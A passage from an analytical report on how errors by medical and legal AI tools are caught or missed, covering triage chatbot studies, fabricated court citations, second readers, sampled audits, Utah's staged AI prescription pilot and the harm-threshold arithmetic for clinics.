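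OpenAI told Pulse Today, a news site for health professionals, that it welcomed independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. It also said it continually updates the model.

### Newer tests

OpenAI's objection has some support. The researchers had told the chatbot to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same 60 case descriptions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four descriptions behind the 51.6% figure, the error rate depended on how the models had to answer:

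| How the researchers asked | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|
| Original wording and answer format | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answered in prose | 50% |
| The same rewritten message, answered with one letter | 21% |

All the prose answers that counted as misses fell into the "24 to 48 hours" category, but their advice was generally to be seen that day. For the diabetic patient without test results, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or the patient couldn't check them. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the prose answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

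This is good evidence that the 51.6% figure depends partly on the test format. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health performs better than the figure suggests, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it. They acknowledge that the models wrote a new answer for each format, so the advice may have changed as well as the scoring.

Conditional advice also leaves the patient to judge whether the condition is met. Someone with diabetes probably owns a glucose meter and knows how to use it. But if a chatbot tells a man at 3 a.m. to go to hospital "if your abdomen is rigid", he has to decide whether it is, and he may not know how to tell.

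A patient can't rely on a chatbot's confidence either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) records 23 cases in which a chatbot rated a psychiatric emergency as less urgent than it was. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 cases, and in nearly 96% of all rated answers.

### Invented cases in court

Language models sometimes invent court cases that seem to support a user's argument. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. The list had reached 2,334 decisions by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

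Most of the American cases involve people without lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the list on October 12 and counted 885 such entries out of 1,492, or 59%. Lawyers accounted for 587.

The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools for most of the decline, and thinks the total is small "all things considered". The latest figure will probably rise, though, because older decisions are still being added. The list grew by 150 between mid-October and November 23, but it has only 117 cases for the whole quarter so far.

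Like a discrepancy rate, the list covers only errors that somebody caught and recorded. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it does not track every fake citation. Invented cases are unusually easy to catch because anyone who looks one up will find that it doesn't exist. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that AI also produces arguments that subtly hurt the person making them. Only somebody who knows the law can catch those, so the number of recorded errors could fall while subtler ones continue.

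Many litigants receive only a warning, as one did in the US Tax Court in May 2025. A Massachusetts judge threw out another litigant's motion but let him refile it. In Mississippi, a woman suing an officer relied mainly on invented cases. The judge dismissed her federal claims against him, partly as a penalty, but let possible state claims go ahead because a child's interests were involved. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 Americans without lawyers whom courts had ordered to pay over their use of AI.

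### Does AI help people who can't afford a lawyer?

AI seems to help people start lawsuits, but there is little evidence that it helps them win. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.3% of the cases filed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9% of those filed afterwards. The share had been nearly flat before the release, and it climbed faster as AI spread. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, but AI use in such cases is common. Stanford researchers found signs of it in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

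Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI writing in complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. Complaints with those signs cited more legal sources, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and the people who filed them were no more likely to win. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) describes another paper that found no improvement in the chance of winning.

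These results don't show that AI made anyone's case worse, because the complaints it helped to write came disproportionately from first-time filers, some of whom might otherwise not have sued. Suppose 100 people would have sued anyway and 46 of them avoid dismissal. AI then leads another 50 people to sue, and 15 of those avoid dismissal. The share of cases that avoid dismissal falls from 46% to 41%, even though 15 more people avoid dismissal and none of the original 100 is worse off. The other 35 new filers have spent time and perhaps the $405 federal filing fee on a case that failed, and the people they sued have had to respond.

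Zhong, a litigant quoted in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, has had some early success and calls AI "a game changer" for people like him, who have no legal training and speak English as a second language. But he manages software engineers at Google, so his case is weak evidence about people who are too poor to hire a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson also finds that the increase in lawsuits doesn't closely match where people have the least money. Both national studies measure plaintiffs' success in federal court, so they can't show whether AI helps a tenant fight an eviction in a local court.

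### Whether anyone catches the error in time

| | Overnight scan in a teaching hospital | Health chatbot used at home | Court filing written with AI and no lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a later check exist? | A senior radiologist reads the scan again | Only if the user seeks care | The opponent and the judge can check it |
| How soon does it come? | Usually within hours | When the user decides to go, or never | After filing, often weeks or months later |
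| Can anyone undo the damage? | Often, if staff can reach the patient in time | It depends on the illness and the delay | The court may allow a corrected filing, but a lost claim or a fine may stand |

A litigant is better protected than other chatbot users in one respect, because the opponent has a strong reason to look for mistakes and usually has a lawyer who can find them. But the opponent wants to win and may wait to point out a fake case until doing so causes the most damage, whereas a radiologist who finds an error in the morning phones the ward as soon as possible.

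The court also checks only what people file. Bloomberg Government reports that an insurer has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability dispute she had already settled. If that is true, the damage began before any judge saw a document. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone with a good claim that it is hopeless, that person may never go to court, and no one will find the error.

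Health advice has the same problem. If a chatbot sends someone with a harmless headache to hospital, a doctor examines them and discovers the false alarm, but someone with a perforated ulcer who is told to stay in bed sees no doctor until they get worse. Hospitals would therefore notice many of a chatbot's false alarms but few of its dangerous reassurances, and might conclude that it was too cautious.

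### Where the comparison with radiology fails

A radiologist who checks an overnight read looks at the same scan as the first reader, but someone who reviews a chatbot conversation sees only what the user typed. If a user didn't mention that his belly was hard, "rest and see how you feel" might look like reasonable advice, and rereading the conversation would not reveal the mistake. A discrepancy rate for chatbots, even one based on every conversation, would miss such cases unless somebody also found out what happened to the user.

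Doctors also disagree about the right answer. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to review 15 disputed answers, the physician's choice fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only six. The physician also didn't think the asthma patient, whose case accounts for 28 of the 33 misses in the original study, necessarily had to go to an emergency department at once. Radiologists disagree too, but a hospital at least has a final read that its doctors have agreed to act on. In court, the judge's ruling serves that purpose, but only for questions that reach the judge.

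The care a person would get without the AI also varies much more when no professional is present. In a teaching hospital, that care usually comes from a trainee, whose accuracy researchers can measure. At home, a person might search the web, call a relative, wait until morning or do nothing, and the same person might choose differently on different nights. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared ChatGPT Health with physicians' judgement, which is a sensible standard for medical advice, but most users would not have had a physician to ask at 3 a.m. A chatbot that sends only half of the people with perforated ulcers to hospital would save lives among those who would otherwise have gone back to bed, but cause deaths among those who would otherwise have called an ambulance.

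## What can replace some of the missing expert review

A clinic can arrange expert review in advance, which is harder for a person using a chatbot alone. Even a few hours a week of a remote radiologist's time can replace part of a morning review, and software can replace a little more. How much this protects patients depends on which of the AI's X-ray readings someone checks and how soon. Several examples below use an invented clinic where an AI reads 30 X-rays a night, and a network of 50 such clinics.

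### Referring uncertain cases

Most programs can attach a probability to an answer. A clinic can act on the answers with high confidence and send the other cases to a radiologist. The share of cases that the program answers is its coverage. A stricter confidence threshold lowers the coverage, and it should also lower the error rate among the answers that remain. Warren Gefter, who argued against autonomous reading at the 2025 radiology meeting, recommends dividing the work this way, according to Carey, in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*

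*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on ultrasound images of lumps in the thyroid, a gland in the neck. Five versions of one model each estimated the chance that a lump was cancerous. If the estimates differed too much, or their average was neither clearly high nor clearly low, the program referred the image to a radiologist. Otherwise it recommended a biopsy or suggested that the patient didn't need one. On the 5,000 images in the collection the researchers used to develop it, the program referred 31%, recommended a biopsy for 60% and suggested no biopsy for 9%, which included only 14 of the 3,574 cancers.

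With the same settings, the program then referred 84% of 614 images from another collection. It was also much worse there at telling cancers from harmless lumps, and its probabilities no longer matched how often lumps were cancerous.

The jump in referrals is partly a success, since it kept the program from answering many unfamiliar cases. But it also leaves radiologists with more X-rays to read. Suppose the fifty clinics' program refers 31% of their 1,500 X-rays a night, and a radiologist needs about 189 seconds for each, as in the trial that RSNA described. The network then needs about 25 hours of reading a night, or three radiologists. If the referral rate rises to 84%, it needs 66 hours, or more than eight radiologists. If it has hired only three, most of the referred X-rays will still be unread in the morning.

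A clinic with no radiologist to call gains much less from a referral. If the program is unsure about the X-ray of the man with the hole in his gut, the clinical officer is no better off than without it, unless he treats the uncertainty as a reason to send the man to a hospital. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* makes a similar point about the drawbacks of withholding answers. Giving up 1.8 percentage points of coverage lowered the error rate among the remaining answers by 1.16 points, so roughly two-thirds of the extra withheld answers would have been wrong. That tradeoff is well worth making if a radiologist was going to read the scan anyway, but it may not be if each withheld answer means a repeat scan or, in a remote clinic, a long journey.

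Referral also does nothing about errors that the program makes with confidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a program on images from inside the gut whose resolution differed from that of its training images. Keeping only the quarter of images with the most certain answers improved every measure:

| | All images | Most certain 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.3% | 85.2% |
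| Normal images recognised | 84.5% | 98.5% |
| Abnormal images recognised | 46.1% | 61.1% |

Even in that quarter, the program missed 39% of the abnormal images. The published figures imply that nearly a fifth of the images it confidently called normal were abnormal. That error rate makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that the method "reliably" picks out normal cases.

A program that misses a tumour may not produce a confidence score. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, programs outlined tumours on liver scans, and the researchers measured confidence within the outlined area. When a program outlined nothing, they had no area to measure, so they set its confidence to zero and referred those scans first. Such scans made up about 19% of one collection. That rule makes sense for patients known to have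 liver tumours, but in a clinic where most patients have no tumour, it would refer nearly every healthy person.

### A second reader

A second reader can catch a confident mistake, provided that reader doesn't make the same one. Suppose two readers each miss 5% of dangerous findings. Among 10,000 such findings, the first misses 500. If the second reader's misses are independent of the first's, the second overlooks 5% of those 500, or 25, and the pair miss 0.25% of the total. If instead the second reader also misses half of what the first missed, 250 findings get past both, or 2.5%. In general:

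share missed by both = first reader's miss rate × share of those misses that the second reader repeats

In the less favourable case, the second reader still halves the number of misses. But anyone who assumed the two readers' errors were independent would expect a twentyfold reduction, and would underestimate the remaining misses by a factor of ten. Gefter argues that AI and radiologists can compensate for one another because they make different types of error. That is partly true, but in the Stockholm comparison of brain scans, a program and the first human readers shared more misses than expected by chance.

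Two programs may also make the same mistakes. The liver study compared three AI designs that process images in quite different ways, and they failed on the same outside cases. Tumour size mattered more than program design. A clinic that buys a second program from another company may therefore get little extra protection against missing the small, faint findings it most needs help with.

*Utility of contemporaneous dual read in the setting of emergency teleradiology reporting* (2017) gives an idea of how much a second human reader helps. Over four months, a teleradiology practice had two radiologists read each of 3,779 examinations from two American centres at the same time. Comparing the reads revealed errors in 145 examinations (3.8%, with a margin of error from 3.2% to 4.4%), and the practice changed those reports. Unlike a morning review, a simultaneous read can correct the report before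 doctors act on it. The 145 include every error that led to a changed report, so fewer would have affected treatment.

It took about 26 extra reads to change one report. A place short of radiologists can't double-read every scan, but it could double-read those where a second read is most likely to help. Errors were more common than average on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis and on MRI of the head or spine, and less common on head CT, spine CT and ultrasound. Scans with more images also had more errors, though the type of scan seemed to explain most of that. An abdominal CT like the one the man had in the teaching hospital would be a high priority for a second read.

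An AI second reader costs far less per scan, but someone has to decide what to do when it disagrees with the first reader. A radiologist can look again, while a clinic with two programs and no radiologist needs a fixed rule. Acting whenever either program flags a patient misses the fewest cases, but it also causes more false alarms. If each program wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients and their false alarms are independent, the pair will flag 19%, which nearly doubles the number of needless treatments or journeys compared with using one program.

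### Expert review after the event

Small hospitals and clinics could copy the teaching hospital's morning review by sending every AI read to a remote radiologist, who would check it hours or days later. Like double reading, this takes a radiologist's time for every scan, but the work can wait for office hours. Daytime radiologists cost less to hire than overnight ones and, on the evidence from Arizona, are slightly more accurate.

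How long a review can wait depends on how quickly the condition does harm. If a radiologist reviews a clinic's X-rays once a week, an error goes uncorrected for three and a half days on average and seven at most. That is probably soon enough for a small shadow on the lung that may be an early cancer, but too late for a patient with a hole in the gut, who needs a surgeon within hours.

A proposal from Utah shows how a regulator can match the delay to the danger. The state is testing an AI that renews repeat prescriptions, and Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposes different checks for several of the riskier drugs:

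| Drug | Main concern | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | Blood sugar, bone loss and hormone problems | Physician visit at day 60, then every three months |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Bleeding | Physician visit at about day 90, then review twice a year |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Salt levels in the blood and blood pressure | Blood test within 30 days of the first refill and physician visit at day 90 |
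| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Dangerous heart rhythms | None, because the AI should not renew it |

Bone loss builds up over months, so a check every three months can catch it. But patients on a drug that reduces clotting can bleed on any day, so the three-month check will come too late for some of them. The memorandum therefore also calls for the AI to ask these patients about bleeding before every refill and to refer anyone who reports a warning sign to a physician.

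Delayed review works only if experts keep up with the AI's reads. In Britain, an estimated 330,000 X-rays had been waiting more than 30 days for a report, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. That cutoff was not based on medical safety. A clinic that adopts delayed review should have experts start with the X-rays that could show the most urgent problems, even when the AI calls them normal, and it needs a way to reach patients who have gone home.

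### Checking a sample

Radiologists who can't review every read can still check a random sample. If they find no misses in *n* reads, the true miss rate is probably below 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. This quick estimate is called the rule of three.

The rule comes from asking how high the rate could be without making a clean sample very unlikely. If the program misses something serious in a share *p* of its reads, the chance that *n* reads contain no miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

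(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 checked reads without a miss. If the experts find a single miss, the total needed rises to about 4,700.

A good program can easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 reads without a miss. A regulator who requires no misses in 3,000 reads is in practice requiring a program several times better than the limit.

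The invented clinic reads 30 X-rays a night. If it audits 5% of them, it checks an average of 1.5 a night and needs 2,000 nights, or about five and a half years, to check 3,000. The manufacturer will almost certainly have changed the software by then, and the evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. Fifty such clinics that pool their results check 75 a night and need 40 nights.

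Pooling works only if the clinics' error rates are alike. Suppose the program misses nothing at 49 clinics but misses something in 2% of reads at the fiftieth, which has an old X-ray machine. The average rate across the network is 0.04%, which is below the limit, but the rate for patients at the fiftieth clinic is 20 times the limit. In 40 nights the auditors check about 60 reads from that clinic, and there is a 30% chance that none of them contains a miss. A network can reduce this risk by checking more reads at clinics with unusual equipment or patients.

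The result also depends on what the auditors count. If one patient in 20 has something seriously wrong, 3,000 reads include about 150 such patients. A clean audit then shows that the program misses serious illness in fewer than 0.1% of all patients, but the program could still be missing it in 2% of the patients who have it.

A sample that isn't random can mislead. In *Double Reading of Outsourced CT/MR Radiology Reports*, Vendrell, Frandon and colleagues (2018) studied a French teleradiology company that reported 134,169 examinations for 36 hospitals and other centres over 18 months. Four professors gave second opinions on 2,040 of them (1.5%) and found 59 major disagreements (2.9%). But the professors chose which examinations to review, reviewed only as many as they had time for, and could see the first report.

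As a result, the 2.9% depends heavily on who had spare time. The professor of bone and joint imaging checked 901 scans and recorded a major disagreement on 0.3%. The chest specialist checked 754 and recorded 6.4%, partly because he tended to look for unsuspected blood clots in the lung. The abdominal specialist checked only 70 and recorded 8.6%. If all four had checked equal numbers of scans and their individual rates had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been 4.0%. The sample did not include the company's X-rays, which were more than half of its work. All four professors owned shares in the company.

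When the professors found a major disagreement, they phoned the first radiologist and told the patient's doctor, so the audit could help those 59 patients. The company had also reported on about 60,000 CT and MRI scans that nobody checked. If the same 2.9% applied to them, about 1,700 more patients had reports with a major error or dispute. That rate is a guess, given how the professors chose their scans.

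### Releasing the AI in stages

A regulator can require full review at first and relax it as evidence accumulates, as in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, for example, which began in January 2026. The AI, run by a company called Doctronic, asks patients about their health, checks their pharmacy records and decides whether to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

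The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages of physician review. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

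The state has since made the first stage stricter. Spread over 190 drugs, the original 250 cases would have averaged little more than one per drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves forward separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. This is a clear improvement, but by the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error would still be compatible with a serious-error rate as high as 1.2%.

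The state published results from the first five months in May. Per 1,000 requests, the percentages that Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports work out as follows:

| The AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72%) | First physician agreed (91%) | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second approved | About 43 |
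| Renew | Neither physician approved | About 22 |
| Pass to a physician (28%) | Physician agreed (69%) | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Physician thought it overcautious (31%) | 87 |

The state's summary emphasises that at least one of two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. That figure is biased in the AI's favour, because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first approved, they would probably have questioned some of them. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes a fairer comparison when it reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other.

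The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay, both the AI and the physician could approve a drug that the hospital had stopped. The policy memorandum lists discharge notes, recent blood tests and new diagnoses among the information a pharmacy record may lack. It recommends encouraging but not requiring patients to share their full medical records, since many ordinary renewals also happen without them.

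About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements as minor to moderate. It also said there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. The state has since started an independent evaluation. Because a physician approved every renewal, the absence of incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would do alone. Seven months in, the trial was still in its first stage.

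Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial in April. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that physicians were reviewing every case. That answers the objection only for the trial's first stage. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects to the later stages because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and an AI that renews the drug without a physician may miss that chance.

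The rules for the later stages also need to be unambiguous. Fierce Healthcare describes the second stage as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to check all 1,000. Finding no errors in 100 checks would rule out only error rates above 3%, while finding none in 1,000 would rule out rates above 0.3%. Michelle Mello of Stanford also worries that once a state has accepted a tool, the company may change it substantially without facing the same scrutiny again. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* calls this "scope creep".

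In Utah's newer trials, such as one in which an AI treats mild acne, two physicians must approve every prescription at first. The company can apply to move to the next stage only after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no failures to stop for an excluded patient, such as someone who is pregnant. Under a rule added in these trials, a severe harmful event returns the program to full review, but somebody must first connect the harm with the AI and report it. In October 2026 the state approved three more trials that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

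Staged release could suit a clinic with no radiologist because the approach requires many expert reads for only a short time. At 30 X-rays a night, a remote radiologist would finish the first 250 in nine nights and the next 1,000 about five weeks later. After that, the clinic would depend on sampling.

### Noticing when accuracy falls

A program that was accurate when it was released can get worse when a clinic buys a new X-ray machine, a different disease spreads or the manufacturer updates the software. This is called drift. In a teaching hospital, the senior radiologists would notice that they were correcting more reports. In a clinic where no radiologist does a final read, the AI's reports look the same as before and staff have no corrections to count.

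Carey quotes Gefter as saying in December 2025 that fully autonomous AI would need reliable, continuous, real-time methods of detecting drift, "which, frankly, do not exist currently". A newer method, *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), is meant to keep the error rate among a language model's answers below a chosen limit as the data change. It adjusts the model only if the adjustment improves accuracy on new data without reducing it on old data. But it needs batches of cases with known correct answers, and in a clinic an expert would have to supply those answers. The method could make better use of a sampled audit, but it can't replace one or give a warning in real time.

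Staff can notice some warning signs without an expert. In a clinic doing 30 scans a night, the thyroid program's change from referring 31% of scans to 84% would have raised referrals from about 9 a night to 25, and staff would have noticed on the first night. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. Suppose a program that normally flags 5% of X-rays starts missing a fifth of those, so it flags only 4%. The clinic would need about 3,500 X-rays, or nearly four months, to have a good chance of detecting the drop. Even then, someone would have to check the images to tell whether the program had got worse or the patients had got healthier.

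Another inexpensive test is to rerun the software on a stored set of X-rays with known answers after every update. This can reveal a bad update, but not a problem with a new X-ray machine or a new kind of patient, because the stored images stay the same.

An audit measures accuracy directly, but slowly. If it covers one read in 20, the clinic makes on average 20 serious errors for each one the auditors see. If a fault raised the error rate to 5%, the clinic would make those 20 errors in about 13 nights, and a single error in the sample might not convince anybody that something had changed.

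### Which patients each measure protects

Ranked by how much they protect the patient whose scan the AI has just read, the measures come out in this order:

| Measure | Protection for the present patient | Protection for later patients |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous second reader | Yes, unless both readers make the same mistake | Yes, if the clinic records the disagreements |
| Referral of uncertain cases | Only if the AI is unsure and somebody can take the case | Some, if experts' answers lead to better settings |
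| Delayed expert review | Only if the condition does harm more slowly than the review arrives | Yes |
| Staged release | Yes in the first stage, sometimes in the second, rarely after that | Yes, while the program and patients stay similar |
| Sampled audit | Only for the few patients in the sample, and often too late | Yes |
| Drift monitoring | Almost none | Yes, after a delay |

Second reading ranks above referral because it can catch errors the program makes with high confidence. But it needs a reader for every scan, so a network with little expert time may protect more people by referring a third of its cases. The lowest-ranked measures are the cheapest, so they are the most likely to survive a tight budget. A clinic that adopted only those could find out within a few months that its program misses free air in the abdomen, and fix it, but this would not help the man whose scan the program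 misread on the first night.

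## How to calculate the risk worth accepting in each setting

The same AI can be a large improvement in one place and a danger in another. To find out which, a hospital or clinic can compare the harm the AI would cause with the harm patients would suffer without it. The error rates, harms and costs below are illustrative unless a source is cited.

### Comparing the AI with the realistic alternative

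The basic rule is to allow the AI if it lowers the expected harm per read compared with the realistic alternative, which is the care a patient would get in that place without the AI. With the same figures as before (1 unit of harm for an uncorrected error, 0.05 for one that the morning review catches, and a 90% catch rate), the average error causes 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145 units of harm. Multiplying that by the number of errors gives the total harm.

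| Who reads the scan | Serious error rate | Catch rate | Average harm per error | Harm per 10,000 reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee, then morning review | 2% | 90% | 0.145 | 29 |
| AI, then morning review | 2% | 90% | 0.145 | 29 |
| AI alone | 2% | 0% | 1 | 200 |
| Non-specialist alone | 8% | 0% | 1 | 800 |

In a clinic where a non-specialist would otherwise read the scan alone, the AI cuts the harm by three quarters, from 800 units to 200. In a hospital where it replaces both the trainee and the review, it raises the harm nearly sevenfold, from 29 to 200. The highest error rate that a new AI can have without making patients worse off is

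alternative's error rate × (average harm per error with the alternative ÷ average harm per error with the AI)

For an unreviewed AI in the hospital, this gives 0.29%, as before. In the clinic it gives 8%, almost 28 times as much.

The lack of checking doesn't affect the comparison in the clinic, because nobody catches the non-specialist's errors either. That would change if the AI made people less careful. Suppose a clinical officer who is unsure of an X-ray asks the patient to come back the next day. If this habit catches half of the officer's errors, and each caught error still does 0.2 units of harm, the officer's total falls from 800 units to 480. If the officer keeps the habit after the AI arrives and it also catches half of the AI's errors, the total falls to 120. If the officer drops the habit because the AI reports "normal", the total is 200. The AI is still an improvement, but the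 clinic has lost 80 units of protection that required almost no resources.

### Adding false alarms

So far, the calculation has counted only missed findings as serious errors. But an AI also raises false alarms, and a patient may travel a long way because of one.

Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the disease, *B* the benefit of acting when the patient has it, and *C* the cost of acting when the patient doesn't. (This capital *C* has nothing to do with the catch rate, *c*.) Acting gains *p* × *B* on average and loses (1 − *p*) × *C*, so it is worthwhile when

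*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues credit this rule to a 1975 paper by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. They call the rule one of the most important advances in medical decision-making, but say doctors seldom use it at the bedside.

Suppose a program finds a suspicious shadow on a lung, and sending the patient to hospital brings a benefit of 19 if the shadow is dangerous. If the hospital is an hour away by road and a needless trip brings a loss of 1, the clinic should send anyone whose chance of disease is above 1/20, or 5%. If the patient has to fly and a needless trip brings a loss of 4, the threshold rises to 4/23, or about 17%.

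Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients have a dangerous shadow. The program flags 18 of them, along with 98 of the other 980. A flagged patient has a 15.5% chance of disease (18 in 116), which is enough to justify the drive but not the flight. The clinic that relies on flights could choose a stricter setting that flags 14 of the sick patients and 39 of the others. Or it could send the 116 flagged X-rays to a remote radiologist, who might confirm 16 of the 18 true warnings and dismiss 88 of the 98 false ones.

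| How the clinic uses the program | Sick patients sent | Others sent | Net benefit by road | Net benefit by air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends everyone flagged | 18 | 98 | 244 | −50 |
| Uses the stricter setting | 14 | 39 | 227 | 110 |
| Asks a radiologist about each flagged X-ray | 16 | 10 | 294 | 264 |

Net benefit is 19 for each sick patient sent, minus 1 for each other patient sent by road or 4 for each sent by air. The clinic that relies on flights does more harm than good if it acts on every warning, although the same program works well for the clinic on the road. A manufacturer therefore can't choose the best setting for every customer. The radiologist helps both clinics but is worth far more to the one that relies on flights, and has to read only about one X-ray in nine.

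Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), covers cases where a further test is available and gives two thresholds. The doctor should do nothing below the lower one, treat at once above the higher one, and test first between them. A city hospital can order a CT scan when an X-ray is doubtful. In a clinic without a scanner, the remote radiologist's opinion is the further test. If there is no radiologist either, the officer has to choose between sending the patient and doing nothing.

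How much each harm matters also depends on the patient. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. Some patients thought a clot was 22 times as bad as a bleed, while others thought them equally bad. The drug was worth taking if the risk of another clot was above 0.3% for the first group and above 5.9% for the second. Similarly, a patient who would lose a month's wages by flying to hospital may reasonably want stronger evidence than the clinic does.

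False alarms could reverse the comparison between the AI and the non-specialist, but only where they lead to flights. If acting rightly averts 1 unit of harm, a needless trip causes about 0.05 units by road and 0.21 by air. The AI prevents 600 units of harm per 10,000 reads by missing less. Even a needless road trip after every read would cause only 500 units, but about 2,850 extra needless flights would cancel the benefit. The British program that cleared normal chest X-rays had a false alarm rate that high. It wrongly flagged about 3,450 in every 10,000, though it also missed very little.

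### How fast and how permanent the harm is

A morning review protects patients best when their condition can wait until morning. For a slow-growing tumour, correcting an error the next day might leave only 0.01 units of harm, so the reviewed hospital service would cause about 22 units per 10,000 reads. For a hole in the gut, late correction might leave 0.6 units, and the same service would cause 128. An unreviewed AI would cause 200 either way. To match the reviewed service, it would need an error rate of 0.22% for the tumour and 1.28% for the hole in the gut.

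An unreviewed AI does more harm than the hospital's reviewed service, but the gap is smallest for the most urgent scans because review helps those patients least. Urgent scans still aren't safe to leave to an AI. They need a better first read or an earlier second one.

Speed is another advantage of the AI. In the Turkish hospital that Damar and colleagues studied, the program's result was ready about an hour before the radiologist's report. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have an urgent finding, the first reader finds 800 of these, and an hour's wait harms each of those 800 patients by 0.05 units. The wait then adds 40 units of harm to the human service's 29, making 69. An AI that reads at once causes 29 if the morning review is kept, which supports the Rajpurkars' proposal for AI first reads at night. Without the review, the AI still causes 200, so its speed would justify dropping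 the review only if an hour's wait harmed each patient by more than 0.21 units.

The threshold for acting is lower when failing to act could cause permanent harm. For the man with the hole in his gut, who may die without surgery, the benefit of correctly deciding to fly him might be 99 instead of 19, so the threshold for a flight is 4/103, or about 4%. A warning with a 15.5% chance of being right would easily justify flying him, although it did not justify flying the patient with a shadow on the lung.

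### Not knowing the local error rate

The 2% in these calculations would normally come from a test somewhere else, and such figures can be a poor guide to performance in a new setting. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers often measure this kind of program by the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a patient who will develop the condition than to one who won't, so a result of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results between 0.47 and 0.83 for the model's first version in outside tests.

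The second version did better, scoring 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four large American health systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* still found large differences between institutions and many false alarms, and recommended that each hospital test the model on its own patients. A remote clinic probably differs more from these health systems than they do from one another.

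The simplest way to allow for this is to average over the possibilities. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the AI's error rate in the clinic is 2%, a 30% chance that it is 6% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The average is 5%, or 500 units of harm per 10,000 reads. This is still lower than the non-specialist's 800, but the AI's advantage is half what it was before. Two fifths of the expected harm comes from the 10% chance of a 20% error rate, at which the AI would do two and a half times as much harm as the non-specialist.

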